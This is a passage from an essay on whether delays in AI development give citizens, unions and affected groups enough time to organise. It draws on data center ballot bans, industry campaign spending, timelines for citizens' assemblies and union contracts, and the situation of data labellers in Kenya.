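The Future of Life Institute's poll is more directly about AI, and 64 per cent of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But because the question mentioned safety, the poll doesn't show how many people share the translator's doubt. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask whether AI should replace most human work if it could do so safely.

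### What the other side did with the time

Companies and investors have also been organising over the same months. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million in August 2025, over a year before the midterms. Mother Jones reports that Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the 2026 elections, the most any individual has contributed in one cycle. Much of that presumably had little to do with AI, since Musk has many other reasons to support Republicans.

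The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that companies and their allies outspent citizens by about 100 to 1 in the local contests. The estimate comes from one side, but the imbalance was plain in some places. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) describes a group funded partly by Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce that knocked on doors, gave out yard signs and ran advertisements against the ban. Its side won about a fifth of the vote.

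Campaign spending seems to have had little effect where voters faced one clear question about a place they knew. It may have more effect in congressional elections, where voters weigh many issues at once, or in a committee that settles a bill's details with few people watching. A two-year delay always includes a congressional election, so the translator's union should expect at least one large campaign against it before the delay ends.

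Developers have also had time to adapt. The lawyers writing in The National Law Review advise them to confirm which permits are already safe from new rules, rewrite contracts to share the risk of a ban, and approach communities early with offers on power, water and jobs. Early offers might give residents better terms, but they might also win over enough people to prevent the next petition.

### How long organising takes

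People can organise some things within six weeks, but few that would change the direction of AI. Nicole Nawman began her petition for a ban in Urbana on 7 July and handed it in a week later with enough signatures, but voters had to wait until November. The table lists this case and some slower ones.

| What people did | Time taken | Within six weeks? | Within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected signatures for Urbana's ban | 1 week | Yes | Yes |
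| Took the ban from first signature to vote | 17 weeks | No | Yes |
| Ireland's citizens' assembly deliberated on abortion | About 5 months, 2016–17 | No | Yes |
| The same assembly's first session on abortion to a new law | About 2 years, 2016–18 | No | No |
| American unions won a first contract | 465 days on average | No | No |
| The European Union's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | Over 3 years, 2021–24 | No | No |

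The figure for unions comes from a 2022 Bloomberg Law analysis and covers only unions that reached a contract. A union that began bargaining on the first day of a two-year delay would typically have a contract about nine months before the delay ended. But it would first have to recruit members and win recognition, and American labour law gives freelancers, including most translators, no right to bargain collectively.

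Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is far too short for anything below the first row. Even a six-month pause, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, would be long enough for a citizens' assembly to reach conclusions but not for a parliament to act on them. Ireland's assembly finished its work on abortion in April 2017, voters decided the issue in May 2018, and the law followed that December.

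In these comparisons, people start organising when the pause begins. Most will have started earlier, so the pause has to cover only the steps they haven't finished. In Upper Sandusky, campaigners learned just before the August deadline that they were 20 valid signatures short. They collected another 50 in the last hours, officials accepted 37 of them, and nearly 77 per cent of voters later approved the ban. A few more days in August would have helped the campaigners more than an extra six months the year before.

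The timing of a pause can matter as much as its length. On 26 March, a statewide campaign in Ohio got permission to collect signatures for a constitutional ban. It needed 413,487 by 1 July to get the ban on the 2026 ballot, but fell short and is now aiming for 2027. Six more weeks before July might have been enough, but a pause of that length in December can't bring the next election closer. Anthropic's delay runs past 3 January, when a new Congress takes office, so campaigners could use it to find sponsors for a bill, but only Anthropic can extend it until a vote.

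### People and others who can't organise

Some affected groups can't organise even if they have more time. Future people may have to live with decisions that are locked in now, but they can't take part in making them. Animals can't either, although farmers may use AI to manage animals' lives. If digital minds ever exist, their developers might control whether they can speak at all. A delay helps these groups only if other people use it on their behalf, and those people may misjudge what the groups need.

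A government can appoint someone to do this. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but can't overrule them. The canton of Zurich employed a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases until 2010, the year Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers in every canton.

Children are in a better position because they will reach voting age. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so a two-year delay would give roughly eight million more of them a vote before the new systems arrived. This is one way a delay widens consent even if nobody organises.

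People who label data for AI companies can organise, but at some risk. In Kenya, Daniel Motaung lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise fellow content moderators at Sama, a contractor for Facebook. In May 2023 more than 150 workers who had labelled data or removed disturbing posts for contractors of several technology companies met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Some had earned less than $2 an hour. Many such workers have short contracts and sign confidentiality agreements, which makes it hard for them even to compare conditions.

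Labellers' employers can also move work much faster than Amazon can move a data center. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya at short notice. Unlike Sunbury residents, who can vote on land that can't be moved, a Kenyan labeller who asks for better pay may find that her job has gone to another country by the end of the week. A pause on training could worsen her position by reducing the available work, unless her union used the time to organise in other countries too.
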